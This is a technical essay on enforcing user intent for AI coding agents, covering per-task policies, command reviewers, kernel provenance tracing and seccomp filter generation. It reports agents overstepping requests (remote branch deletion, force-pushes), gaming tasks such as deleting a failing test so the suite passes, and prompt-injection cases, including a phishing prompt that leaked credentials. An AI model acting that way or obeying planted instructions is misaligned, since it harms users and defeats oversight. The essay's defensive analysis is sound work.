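GitHub can check what a token permits, and the kernel can check what a process may do, but neither has a record of what the user wanted. People usually call this missing information the user's intent, but the term covers at least four different things, and a sandbox can respect one while violating another.

### Four things "intent" can mean

Suppose the repository contains an old `legacy/` directory, and the agent runs `rm -r legacy/` while fixing the test. The command makes the same system calls in every case in this table.

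| Meaning of intent | The deletion is fine if | The deletion is wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | The request was "fix the test and remove `legacy/`" | The request was "fix the test" |
| What the user authorised | The user owns the directory and has said the agent may delete it | The user said "tidy up a bit", or the directory belongs to a colleague |
| What the agent is trying to do | The agent is clearing away a copy it made an hour ago | The failing test is in `legacy/`, and deleting it makes the suite pass |
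| What a rule's author meant | The author allowed writes to the repository so that the agent could also remove old code | The author was thinking only of edits |

What a user requests and what they authorise are easy to confuse, because a request usually carries some authority. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a delete for those matching a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. Each action was related to the request, but the user had not clearly authorised it. A user can also authorise an action without requesting it, for example by giving standing permission to delete any file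 that Git ignores.

The agent's aim matters less when deciding whether to allow a single command. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it misjudges what a command will affect, planted instructions have hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. In all four cases the right response is to block the command. Knowing the reason helps people fix the agent afterwards, and working it out from logs is a separate problem.

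The Cowork incident was of the fourth kind, because whoever put `api.anthropic.com` on the allowlist had not meant to permit uploads to strangers' accounts.

### Why authorisation has to come from outside

The argument against enforcing the request property with system-call rules has three steps:

1. Two runs can make identical system calls although the user authorised them in only one.
2. As with the two pushes that had the same event trace, a rule over system calls has to allow both runs or refuse both.
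3. To allow only the authorised run, the rule needs information from somewhere else.

One objection to the first step is that the user's request also enters the machine through system calls, because the runtime has to read what the user types. A monitor that recorded the contents of every read would therefore have different traces for "fix the test" and "fix the test and remove `legacy/`". But it would have to interpret English, which requires a person or a language model. It would also miss any permission the user gave in a conversation or an earlier session.

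Even the exact words of a prompt are not enough to establish what the user authorised, because their authority depends on where they come from. After the phishing exercise at Anthropic, colleagues posted the malicious prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The text was a request when an employee pasted it into Claude Code, but in Slack it was only something an agent might come across, so staff added a marker string to alert them if an agent picked it up.

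The second step also has an exception, because authorisation can itself become an event. The user could run a program outside the sandbox that records "deletion of `legacy/` approved" in a place the agent can't write to, and a kernel rule could check for that record. The two traces would then differ because the user supplied the missing information, so the exception supports the conclusion.

Similarly, in Anthropic's tests of Auto Mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer of commands, a version that read only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Letting it read the user's messages too corrected this. Tool calls carry more meaning than system calls, so a rule limited to system calls would presumably do no better.

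### A policy written for each task

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose writing a new policy for every request. Their system, Conseca, works in this order:

1. The user gives the agent a task.
2. A language model writes a policy from the task, the tools' documentation and some context that the developer trusts, such as file names and the addresses in the user's mailbox. It reads no emails or files.
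3. The agent starts work. Ordinary code compares each proposed tool call with the policy and refuses those that don't match, giving a reason that the agent can read.

A malicious email can mislead the agent, but it can't change the policy, because the model that writes the policy never reads it.

One of their example tasks is "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent". The resulting policy let the user, Alice, send mail only to work addresses and only with the word "urgent" in the subject line, and forbade deleting anything. The subject-line condition is a guess at what Alice wanted, and it would block an urgent reply with the subject "Re: server down".

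Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email, with five runs of each. The agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with one that forbade all changes. They also planted an email asking for every message about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded messages even when the user had only asked it to sort the mailbox. With Conseca, it could forward them only if the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Conseca thus allowed an action under one request and refused it under another, which no fixed rule can do. But the experiment used only one planted email in a set of invented tasks, so it does not show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

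For the pull-request task, such a policy might permit edits in the repository, a push to `fix-test` and one new pull request. It would block library upgrades, since the request doesn't mention them. If the fix needs a newer version of a library, the policy is too strict, because the model wrote it before anyone had looked at the code. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit, and also that a policy's quality depends on how well the model understands what the user would want.

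The first limit is worse for coding than for email. The command that runs the tests is often in the repository, and about two thirds of the checkable policies in the survey of instruction files depended on such project knowledge. A policy writer has to read the repository to get this information, but doing so exposes it to whatever outsiders have contributed.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that, for all such schemes, enforcing a policy correctly doesn't show that the policy captures what the user meant. It treats checking this as an open research problem. Even so, Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise platform now checks agents' tool calls against the user's intent with a policy engine based on the approach, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

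### Permissions that change as the task moves on

Sapien, which Tsai and Bagdasarian built with two colleagues, makes the permissions in such a policy depend on the agent's progress, so each step the agent takes rules out others. In one example, where the agent has to forward an invoice and email a summary, the policy permits only two calls that change anything, and the agent can do no more damage after making them.

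Sometimes the permissions also have to grow. If the user writes "do the tasks on my to-do list" and names a web page, Sapien at first permits only fetching that page, then gives the page to the policy-writing model, which writes the rest of the policy. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the task to the page, as if its text were part of the prompt.

This is less clear for a request such as "fix the bug described in issue 41" if a stranger has added "and delete `legacy/`" to the issue. The user relied on the issue to describe the bug, but probably did not authorise the deletion. The policy-writing model has to determine how much the user delegated to the issue, and its input includes the stranger's text.

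The researchers tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker controlled the agent completely and checking whether the policy still left any route to the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office tasks, it left none in 93% to 95% of 949 cases. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, it left none in 65% of 212 cases, against 32% for a simple list of permitted tools. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of the data, usually text that the agent was supposed to write. For example, a policy can ensure that the agent writes only to `interview_summary.md`, but not that the summary reports the rejected candidate as rejected.

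These results probably overstate the protection for coding agents. A policy can describe a payment tool precisely because the recipient and the amount are separate arguments. A tool that runs any Python program takes the whole program as its only argument, so checking it against the user's request would require analysing the code. The researchers switched off such a tool in Toolathlon, but a coding agent needs one to run the tests. Kernel rules can at least limit what the program reaches, and they can roughly follow a task's phases, as when Sandlock withdraws network access once the test runner starts.

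Sapien also relies on the user's request being correct. If the user asks the agent to delete the wrong file, the policy allows it, and a vague request produces a loose policy. Writing the policy took 148 seconds on average for the longer tasks, which is a lot to add to a small bug fix.

### Asking the user

The most direct way to obtain authorisation is to ask the user to approve the exact command just before it runs. This should avoid guesswork, but in practice people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

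Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt, partway through a coding session, displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the figures to support making Auto Mode the default. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if people were approving out of habit.

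Users rejected only 3% of requests for single permissions but 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because users may have rejected a plan for its design without seeing any danger in it. Still, the difference suggests that people give more thought to one question about the whole job than to many questions about its parts. An approved plan would also give a policy writer more information than the original request.

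Auto Mode replaces the user's approval click with a model's judgement about what the user has authorised. The model is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action, or the output of tools, which might contain planted instructions.

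In Anthropic's first evaluation, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, though this is a small sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", the model wrongly treated the request as authorisation for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server.

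### AARM: the kernel as a backstop

If one layer has the user's request and another is hard to bypass, it makes sense to combine them. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, sets out a specification for doing so. A conforming system intercepts each action before it runs and keeps a record of the session, including the original request, earlier actions and the data the agent has accessed. It then sorts the action into a class:

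| Class | Default | Effect of the session's context | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Refuse | None | Dropping the production database |
| Context-dependent deny | Allow | Refuse if the action doesn't fit the request | Emailing an outsider just after reading customer records |
| Context-dependent allow | Refuse | Allow, or ask a person, if the action clearly fits | Deleting the user's own records after "clean up my test data" |
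| Context-dependent defer | Either | Suspend the action until more is known | Changing credentials outside a maintenance window |

In these terms, `rm -r legacy/` would be a context-dependent allow. The system would permit it if the request named the directory and refuse it if the request was only to fix the test. If the user had said "tidy up a bit", the system would suspend the command or ask the user.

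The specification also covers gradual drift from the user's request with no attacker involved. In Errico's example, a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent looks up the client, searches the client's emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, searches for the competitor, and eventually reaches confidential strategy documents. Each step follows plausibly from the one before, so the system compares every action with the original request.

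Errico describes four places to put the checks, and rates a kernel monitor as the hardest to bypass but the one with the least context. It can enforce the forbidden class, for example by blocking known malicious addresses, but it can't decide the other three classes, so a product that relies on eBPF alone may not claim to conform. Errico recommends putting the main checks in a gateway or in the agent's own code, with eBPF as a backstop.

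The weakest part is the measure of how well an action fits the request. Errico suggests comparing the two using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. "Delete the remote branches" is very similar to "clean up old branches", so a high score shows that an action is related to the request, not that the user authorised it. The specification also lists the user's prompts among its untrusted inputs, yet it uses the original request as the standard for everything that follows. Errico reports no tests of how often such a system would decide correctly.

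### What AgentKernel guarantees

AARM's two layers are only loosely connected. After the first approves `sh cleanup.sh`, the kernel applies the same fixed rules to the script as to everything else. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, connect them more tightly by giving the kernel a new list of permitted operations for each tool call:

1. Fixed rules compare the call with the tool's manifest, a declaration of what the tool needs, and with the agent's signed capability boundary, the most it may ever do.
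2. If the rules find the call ambiguous or risky, a language model judges whether it fits the user's goal and may ask a person.
3. A privileged program works out which file paths, network addresses and name lookups the call needs, and loads this list into the kernel as eBPF probes before the tool starts.
4. Every process that the tool starts is subject to the same list.

When several parties set limits, AgentKernel permits only what all of them allow, so a careless operator can't grant more than the developer did.

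The guarantee, which Zou and colleagues call semantic–syscall closure, concerns a tool call *t* with manifest $M_t$ and an agent with boundary $S_{\max}$. It states that the system calls of *t* and all its descendants stay within

$$\mathrm{Allow}(t) = \mathrm{SemanticEval}(t, S_{\max}, M_t, \mathrm{taint})$$

whatever code the tool contains. Here "taint" stands for labels recording how far the agent's data comes from untrusted sources.

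In principle this answers the argument about identical system calls. The list can differ between two runs because the first layer has information that the kernel lacks. But the guarantee gives only half of what the user needs:

$$\mathrm{Calls}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{Allow}(t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Allow}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{Authorised}$$

AgentKernel claims the first. Its property does not imply the second, that the user authorised everything on the list. The user's request is not one of the formula's four inputs. It enters only through the language model in the second step, which runs only when the fixed rules pass a call on to it.

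In the pull-request task, the shell needs to write in the repository to run the tests, so its list contains `/home/dev/app`. That entry also allows a test script to delete `legacy/`. Similarly, a push needs GitHub's address, and that entry allows pushes to `main` as well as `fix-test`. The guarantee can therefore hold while the request and branch properties fail. It also covers only the tool's own processes, not what Docker does when a tool sends it instructions.

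Zou and colleagues class a bad decision that complies with the policy as a reliability problem outside their threat model, and they leave open who should write an agent's capability boundary. They have yet to verify the guarantees formally or measure the system under realistic workloads. One detail of the design also looks weaker than the property, because they describe the privileged program as pausing a process that violates the list and then applying a remedy, which would be too late if the process had already sent a file.

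### When the request itself is at fault

All these designs use the user's request as a standard, so they have trouble when somebody has tampered with it. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a pasted prompt led Claude to send out an employee's Amazon credentials. Claude was trying to do what the employee asked, and the request covered everything it did, but the employee had not knowingly agreed to give the credentials away. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

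Conseca treats the text of the task as trusted, so its policy might well have permitted the upload. Sapien assumes that the prompt comes from the user and does not evaluate it. Under AARM the upload would match the request, and only a rule in the forbidden class would be sure to stop it. AgentKernel would stop it if the developer or operator had left the credentials file or the attacker's server out of the agent's boundary.

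In the last two cases, the protection comes from a rule that ignores intent, such as a Landlock ruleset that grants no access to the `~/.aws` directory. The argument about identical system calls doesn't apply to such a rule, which doesn't need to tell the two runs apart. Setting up a project or fixing a test never requires sending cloud credentials to a stranger, so refusing in both runs doesn't interfere with the user's task. Identical system calls are a problem only for operations that the user sometimes wants.

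If the developer later wants the agent to deploy something to Amazon, the rule will block that authorised action until somebody changes the rule. This is a nuisance, but it keeps the decision to grant access separate from the prompt. The attacker would have had to persuade the employee to edit the sandbox's settings as well as paste in some text.

By August 2026 Anthropic had added a similar category to Auto Mode, called "hard denies". These are actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, that the reviewing model is designed never to approve, even if the user asks for them. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave Auto Mode or run the command personally. Because a model applies these rules, they are less certain than a kernel rule, but they can cover cases that depend on the destination of a push or the sensitivity of a file.

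Rules that ignore intent can't stop a harmful request that needs only the access the job already requires. A phishing email could ask the employee to have Claude "simplify" the project's password check and open a pull request. Claude would edit a file in the repository, run the tests and push a side branch, as it does when it fixes a test. The person who reviews the pull request would have to notice the problem.

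## Linking operating-system records to the agent's decisions

A reviewer who finds a problem in an agent's pull request will want to know which command changed the file, which request led to that command, and what the agent had read by then. The kernel can record the events and the runtime can record the conversation, but someone has to link the two records.

### A provenance graph for one test run

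Whole-system provenance is a history of how a system reached its present state. The kernel records it as a graph of which processes, files and connections influenced which others. Unlike the graph of a SELinux policy, which shows everything the policy permits, this graph shows what happened in one run.

Most such systems follow a World Wide Web Consortium standard with three kinds of node: entities (data, such as files and network packets), activities (processes) and agents. An "agent" here is the user or group on whose behalf a process runs, not an AI agent.

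Suppose the coding agent runs the tests. Part of the graph might look like this:

```
[runtime 1] --starts--> [shell 1] --starts--> [pytest 1]

|

next version

v
(parser.py 3) ----------read by----------> [pytest 2] --writes--> (cache.json 1)

|

next version

v
(.env 1) ---------------read by----------> [pytest 3] --writes--> (report.txt 1)

|

writes

v
                          (pipe 1) --read by--> [runtime 2] --sends to--> <model's host>
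```

Square brackets mark processes, round brackets mark files and pipes, and angle brackets mark connections. The arrows show the direction of data flow. The drawing leaves out the developer's account, the test database and dozens of library files.

The numbers are versions. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes creating a new version of a process or file whenever information flows into it. Without versions, a process that reads a file and then writes to it would appear to depend on its own later output. Versions also preserve the order of events. Here `cache.json` came from version 2 of `pytest`, which had not yet read `.env`, so only `report.txt` and the output in the pipe may contain the password. Following the arrows forwards from `.env` also leads to the model's host.

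### From PASS to CamQuery

*Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) describes PASS, which automatically kept the history of every file. For the command `sort a > b`, it recorded the command line, the environment, the kernel version and the files the process had opened. The researchers were surprised to find the program `mount` in the history of `b` as well. It was there because the standard C library often reads the list of mounted disks, which `mount` writes. The record was correct, but most users would not care about `mount`, so the researchers wrote a tool to filter out such programs.

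PASS recorded where files came from, so its record could omit a process that left no file behind. *Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an infected web server on which a background process keeps contacting the attacker. An administrator who notices the connections can trace them to the break-in only if the record includes that process. The Hi-Fi system recorded processes, messages between them and network traffic from early in the kernel's start-up until shutdown.

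"Hi-Fi: Collecting High-Fidelity Whole-System Provenance" argues that a missing entry can hide a flow of data and a false entry can implicate a harmless program, so a recorder should meet Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. Recording system calls isn't enough, because the kernel does some things without a system call. When an agent runs `./run_tests.sh`, for example, the shell asks the kernel to run the script, and the kernel itself loads the interpreter named in the script's first line. Hi-Fi therefore collected its data at LSM hooks. Most system calls took less than 1% longer, and reads took 6% longer. The hooks don't capture how a program uses a file it has already mapped into its memory, because that doesn't involve the kernel, so the recorder has to assume that data flows whenever it could.

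Hi-Fi's collector runs in the kernel, so ordinary programs cannot alter entries while the collector is recording them. If an attacker takes over the kernel, the only entries that remain reliable are those already on protected storage, such as a write-once disk. An agent's own transcript is weaker evidence because the runtime often saves it under the developer's account, where the agent's commands can edit it unless the sandbox prevents that.

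A recorder at an LSM hook may also log an operation that another security module then refuses. *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, by Bates, Tian and colleagues, addresses this with Linux Provenance Modules, a framework that adds more than 170 hooks, each placed just after a security hook. The framework refuses any operation it fails to record. It also signs network messages between recording machines so that nobody can forge the link between their provenance graphs.

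Early systems for recording provenance in the Linux kernel were hard to maintain. PASS changed 87 existing kernel files and Linux Provenance Modules changed 74, and neither team ported its system to newer kernels. CamFlow, built by Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues in 2017, changed nine. It uses the existing LSM interface and runs after the other modules, so it doesn't record operations they refuse. Recording everything slowed a build of the Linux kernel by 2% and the worst-affected operation of the Redis database by 22%. Users can limit recording to certain programs or files, but the record is then incomplete.

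*Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) extends CamFlow with CamQuery, which lets programs analyse the provenance graph as it grows. In an earlier design, each outgoing transfer triggered a search through the file's ancestors, which took 21 milliseconds on a fairly small graph and longer as the graph grew. CamQuery instead passes labels along the graph as events occur, so no search is needed when a process tries to send data. Only analysis inside the kernel can refuse the operation, because analysis in an ordinary process may not run until after the operation. CamQuery also adds a few LSM hooks, because the existing ones were placed for access control and miss some data flows.

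### The dependence explosion

Like labels, the links in a provenance graph accumulate, because the kernel can't follow data inside a program's memory. If process *p* produces output *o*, the graph has to treat *o* as depending on

$$D(o) = \{\, i : p \text{ received } i \text{ before it produced } o \,\}$$

The set of inputs that could have influenced an output is small for a short program like `sort`, but for a program that runs all day it can include nearly everything the program has read. This problem is known as the dependence explosion.

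*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a user who leaves an email program and the Firefox browser open and, in 29 minutes, visits 11 websites and reads 14 emails. A link in one email leads Firefox to download a trojan. Tracing the trojan back through the system-call log leads to Firefox and from there to 225 connections, only one of them malicious. Picking the connection closest in time wrongly identifies a connection to Google, because Firefox passes file writes to another thread, which does them later.

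Their remedy, BEEP, divides a process into units of work. Long-running programs usually wait in a loop for the next request or click and handle one input per pass. All 94 programs they examined had this structure. BEEP finds the loops by running the program on sample inputs, then modifies the program to log where each unit begins and when one unit passes work to another. BEEP reduced the graph of the trojan attack from 354 edges to 23, and the programs ran less than 1.4% slower. *MPI*, a later system, needs no sample runs because its annotations mark the program's high-level tasks. Other tools treat data as less suspicious after it passes through ordinary programs, or use the processor's record of executed instructions to work out which inputs mattered.

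An agent's runtime is a severe case because one process may run for the whole session, read the output of every command and start every new one. *AgentLoupe* points out that the whole session then becomes a single node in the graph. If a repository search prints a password from `.env` in the first minute, the graph shows every later command as depending on that password.

Splitting the runtime into one unit per tool call shows which call started which processes. But BEEP's units work because a page in one browser tab rarely affects a file saved from another. An agent's runtime sends the model the conversation so far with each request, so an instruction in a file that the agent read at the start can influence the fortieth tool call, unless the runtime has since dropped that text. An investigator therefore can't assume that the calls were independent.

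### Joining the model's messages to kernel events

Programs and the operating system record different things, and *Layering in Provenance Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues) argues that users need both. CamFlow can already attach a program's log entries to the process version that wrote them. An agent's runtime could log tool calls this way, but only if the runtime's developers cooperated.

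*AgentSight* does without their cooperation. Suppose the model replies with the command `pytest && git push`.

1. A probe on the encryption library copies the reply after decryption.
2. The runtime starts a shell. Probes in the kernel add it to a tree of the agent's processes and record the programs it starts, the files it opens and the addresses it connects to. They ignore processes outside the tree.
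3. An ordinary process compares the two streams. It uses three signals to link an event to a reply: descent from the agent's process, a delay of no more than 100 to 500 milliseconds, and text from the reply, such as a file name or command, among the event's arguments.
4. A second language model reads the joined record and judges whether it looks suspicious.

If the tests take a minute, the push falls outside the time window, but descent and the text of the command still match. The signals can also match different replies. Suppose the agent wrote `git push origin main` into `release.sh` an hour ago and now runs `sh release.sh`. The text of the push matches the earlier reply, but the timing matches the later one. The paper calls the links definitive in one place and heuristic in another, and "heuristic" is more accurate.

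AgentSight slowed three Claude Code tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, an average of 2.9%. Each figure comes from three runs, and the largest slowdown was about one second, so variation in the model's response time could account for much of it. In one case study, a project's README sent the agent to a web page with hidden instructions to upload the machine's list of user accounts. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the upload as inconsistent with the agent's task. The other two case studies covered an agent stuck repeating a failed search and a team of six agents delaying one another. None of the three case studies measured how many links were wrong or how often the second model raised a false alarm.

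Agents can also cause events outside their own process tree. Suppose an agent writes a `pre-push` script, and the developer later runs `git push` from their own terminal. Git runs the script, but AgentSight excludes it because the developer's shell started Git. *AgentLoupe* (October 2026) handles such cases by numbering each interaction with the model. The thread that sent the request passes the number to its child processes, to files they write, and from there to any process that opens the files. Each independent prompt gets a new number with a pointer to the old one, so that a session doesn't merge into one chain.

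In one test, an agent installed a scheduled job that opened a connection to an attacker an hour later, and AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the interaction that caused it. In another, AgentLoupe linked an instruction planted in `AGENTS.md` during one session to a command that ran in the next. Its developers acknowledge they haven't measured how often its labels spread too far or get lost.

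Agent-Warden, which Cui and colleagues presented in September 2026, also follows files, but it doesn't record prompts or tool calls. It marks the process that the user designates as the agent. The mark spreads through child processes and files much as ActPlane's labels do, and it also passes to the parent when a marked process exits. A mark passes to or from a file only after the read or write has succeeded, so a refused read leaves no false link. The kernel part updates the marks and reports each new link, and an ordinary process assembles the graph.

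Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden by having an agent's script write a temporary file and rename it. An unrelated monitoring script then started `cat` to read the file. Agent-Warden kept the mark through the rename, passed it to `cat`, and passed it to the monitoring script when `cat` exited. Langfuse, a tool that records what an instrumented agent reports about itself, recorded nothing after the agent's own part. Both versions of Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs on each of two computers. The rules worked reliably in this one prepared scenario, but the test does not measure what share of links they would find in ordinary work.

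| | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's messages | Recorded | Recorded | Not recorded |
| Kernel events | Programs, files and connections in the agent's process tree | Programs, files and connections of any process that a label reaches | Process starts and exits; reads, writes and renames of regular files |
| Basis of a link | Descent, timing and matching text | A number for each model interaction | A mark that starts at the agent's process |
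| Tests | Three case studies | Two case studies | One scenario, 120 runs |
| Slowdown | 0.4–4.9% | 4.5–8.0% | 0.2–3.5% |

The slowdowns come from different workloads and aren't directly comparable. Agent-Warden's figures come from a synthetic loop of process and file operations, and the higher of them come from a slower ARM computer.

An investigator using Agent-Warden would still have to match its graph against the runtime's log to connect a file to a particular tool call. Cui and colleagues leave this to future work. Agent-Warden misses pipes, sockets, memory-mapped files and io_uring, so it would not record the connection that a `git push` makes. Its marks on files disappear if the machine restarts or the kernel drops the file's inode from memory, whereas CamQuery stores its marks on disk with the file. When a process exits, Agent-Warden passes its mark to the parent process. If the parent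 has already exited, the mark may go to a system process such as `systemd`, and every service that `systemd` started afterwards would inherit it.

None of the three meets Hi-Fi's standard for a complete record. AgentSight and AgentLoupe attach most of their probes to system calls, so they probably miss file operations that a program submits through io_uring.

### Agents inside virtual machines

A recorder in the host's kernel can't follow processes inside a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. Anthropic reports that companies evaluating Claude Cowork asked why their endpoint security software, which monitors employees' computers for intrusions, could not inspect the agent's work. The virtual machine appeared to that software as one opaque process. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

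In a provenance graph on the host, the virtual machine would be a single node connected to every shared file its programs accessed. Running the recorder inside the virtual machine would show which program accessed which file, but a program that took over that machine's kernel could then tamper with the record.

Cowork's current design also makes this linking harder, because the loop that talks to the model and the commands it issues run on different kernels. Anthropic moved the loop out of the virtual machine because a failure there had made the whole product unusable, but it kept code execution inside. As a result, the process tree no longer connects a tool call to its effects. To restore the connection, the program that passes commands into the virtual machine would have to attach an identifier to each one.

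### What a link establishes

Suppose the agent made the test suite pass by deleting `tests/test_parser.py`. A good record traces the deletion to the fourteenth tool call and lists the files and web pages the agent had read by then. It doesn't show why the model chose to delete the test. The model may have judged the test obsolete, followed a comment in the code, or taken the easiest way to a passing suite. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime that links each model call to the tools, approvals and effects that followed, likewise claims only to record structure, not to identify what caused the model's choice.

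Anthropic argues that an attack arriving through a tool's output is hard to reconstruct, because once the hidden instructions have led the agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. This is too strong if the record includes the model's traffic, where an investigator can at least find the hidden instructions. Showing that the model acted on them takes more evidence.

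One source of evidence about an agent's decisions is the model's own account. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a runtime that refuses to run a command until the model has declared what kind of action it is taking, and keeps the declarations in a journal. The journal exposed 90% of the 49 runs in which two open-weight models gamed their task instead of solving it. The declarations are useful, but they come from the model whose behaviour is in question, and its stated reasons may not be its real ones. Kernel records can show that a call declared as read-only wrote files, but if the model says it removed an obsolete test, they can't show whether the test was obsolete.

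Another approach is to replay the agent's run with the conversation changed. *Agent libOS* describes a system called AttriGuard, which does this to infer whether a tool call came from the user's request or from untrusted text. Because a language model's behavior varies between runs, the investigator needs enough replays to estimate how often the call occurs with and without the suspect text. If the agent deletes the test just as often without any outside text, the cause is probably the user's request or the model itself.

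## Deriving policies from program code or observed runs

The simplest way to derive a policy from a record of a program's run is to permit everything in the record and refuse the rest. An administrator can also analyse the program's code and permit every operation it could perform. Both methods save a person from listing the files, connections and system calls the program needs, but neither takes into account what someone wants the program to do.

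Let $D$ be the set of operations that the program performed in the recorded runs, $C$ the set it could perform in some run, and $A$ the set that a complete analysis of the code allows. Then

$$D \subseteq C \subseteq A$$

The set $W$ of operations that somebody wants to permit can overlap these sets in any way. A policy made from the record blocks operations in $W$ but not in $D$, so the program may fail later, and it permits operations in $D$ but not in $W$. A policy made from a complete analysis of the code never breaks the program, but it permits everything in $A$, including operations outside $W$.

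### Finding the possible system calls in the code

DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues, in *sysfilter*, describe a tool that derives a seccomp filter from a compiled program without its source code. It works in five steps:

1. It collects the program and the shared libraries that the program needs. Each file lists its libraries, which may list more.
2. It divides the code into functions and builds a call graph, which shows which functions call which. It begins where the program begins and follows each call to its target, including calls into libraries.
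3. It adds functions that the program might call through a pointer.
4. In the functions it has collected, it finds each instruction that enters the kernel and works backwards to the system-call number.
5. It writes a filter that permits these numbers and kills the process if it makes any other call.

The fourth step is usually easy because compiled code tends to set the number just before entering the kernel:

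```
mov $41, %eax
syscall
```

Here the system call number is 41, which is `socket`. If the number comes from memory, sysfilter stops or prints a warning, because the filter might be incomplete. The researchers could not build filters for the emulator QEMU or the testing tool stress-ng, which contain code that can make any system call.

The call graph matters because the standard C library, which most programs use, contains code for nearly every system call. A filter that allowed every system call found in the library would block almost nothing.

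Calls through pointers make the result broader than necessary. Git, for example, looks up each subcommand's function in a table and calls it through a pointer. The call instruction doesn't contain the function's address, so the analysis has to assume that any function in the table could run. A filter for Git therefore permits the system calls that `git push` makes, even if the agent only runs `git status`.

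sysfilter assumes that a pointer may lead to any function whose address appears in the program or its libraries. It then removes functions whose addresses appear only in code that the program can never reach. In an example with 11 functions, it keeps eight, or five if the file includes the names and boundaries of its data tables.

*Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2020) presents Chestnut, a tool that matches functions by type instead. If a call through a pointer passes one number and expects one back, Chestnut considers only functions that take and return a number. This permits some unnecessary system calls but avoids a slow analysis of pointers. For the Nginx web server, Chestnut was 73 times faster than an earlier tool that did that analysis.

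### Calls removed and programs broken

In 2001, before seccomp existed, Wagner and Dean used static analysis to find which sequences of system calls a program could make. A monitor could then treat any other sequence as a possible intrusion. According to DeMarinis and colleagues, their method required recompiling the program and its libraries. Later tools record which calls a program can make and ignore their order, which suits seccomp because its filters keep no state.

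*Confine* (Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues) derives one filter for a whole container, which packages a program with the files it needs. It observes the container for 30 seconds to see which programs start, then analyses their code. An administrator has to list any program that starts later.

| Tool | Programs tested | System calls | Breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| sysfilter | 411 programs, with about 38,500 tests | Median of 90 permitted out of 347, in a wider study of about 30,400 Debian programs | None in the tests |
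| Confine | 150 container images | At least 145 of 326 removed in about half the images, and at least 100 in every image | None reported |
| Chestnut | 18 programs | On average, 302 of 349 removed when working from source code and 288 when working from compiled programs | `git diff` and `git log`, until the researchers added recorded calls |

The two Git commands broke because Git can start a separate program, such as a pager that displays long output one screen at a time. That program inherits Git's filter, which lacked some calls the program needed. Chestnut's prototype also missed some calls that the programs made themselves, up to 13 for the SQLite database, and recording supplied those too. Canella and colleagues attribute these misses to shortcuts in the prototype. They also ran a filtered Nginx on a real website for six months, and it handled about 100,000 requests without making a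 forbidden call.

The filters are still fairly loose. Chestnut permitted 105 or 106 calls for Nginx, depending on the method, but Nginx made only about 50 of them in the tests. The PDF tool mutool made only about a quarter of its permitted calls. These figures probably overstate the excess, because the tests may have failed to trigger some calls.

Later work tries to tighten such filters by changing them as a program runs. A server may need certain calls only while it starts up. *About Temporal System Call Specialization* (Ghavamnia, Palit et al., 2020) presents tools that remove them afterwards, and *SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos et al., 2023) does this for compiled programs. *SysXCHG* (Gaidis, Atlidakis and Kemerlis, 2023) addresses the inheritance problem that broke Git by letting a process replace its filter instead of only adding to it. This slowed a set of real programs by at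 most 1.71%. However, a program could then gain calls by starting another program, so it matters more which programs it may start.

### Turning recorded runs into rules

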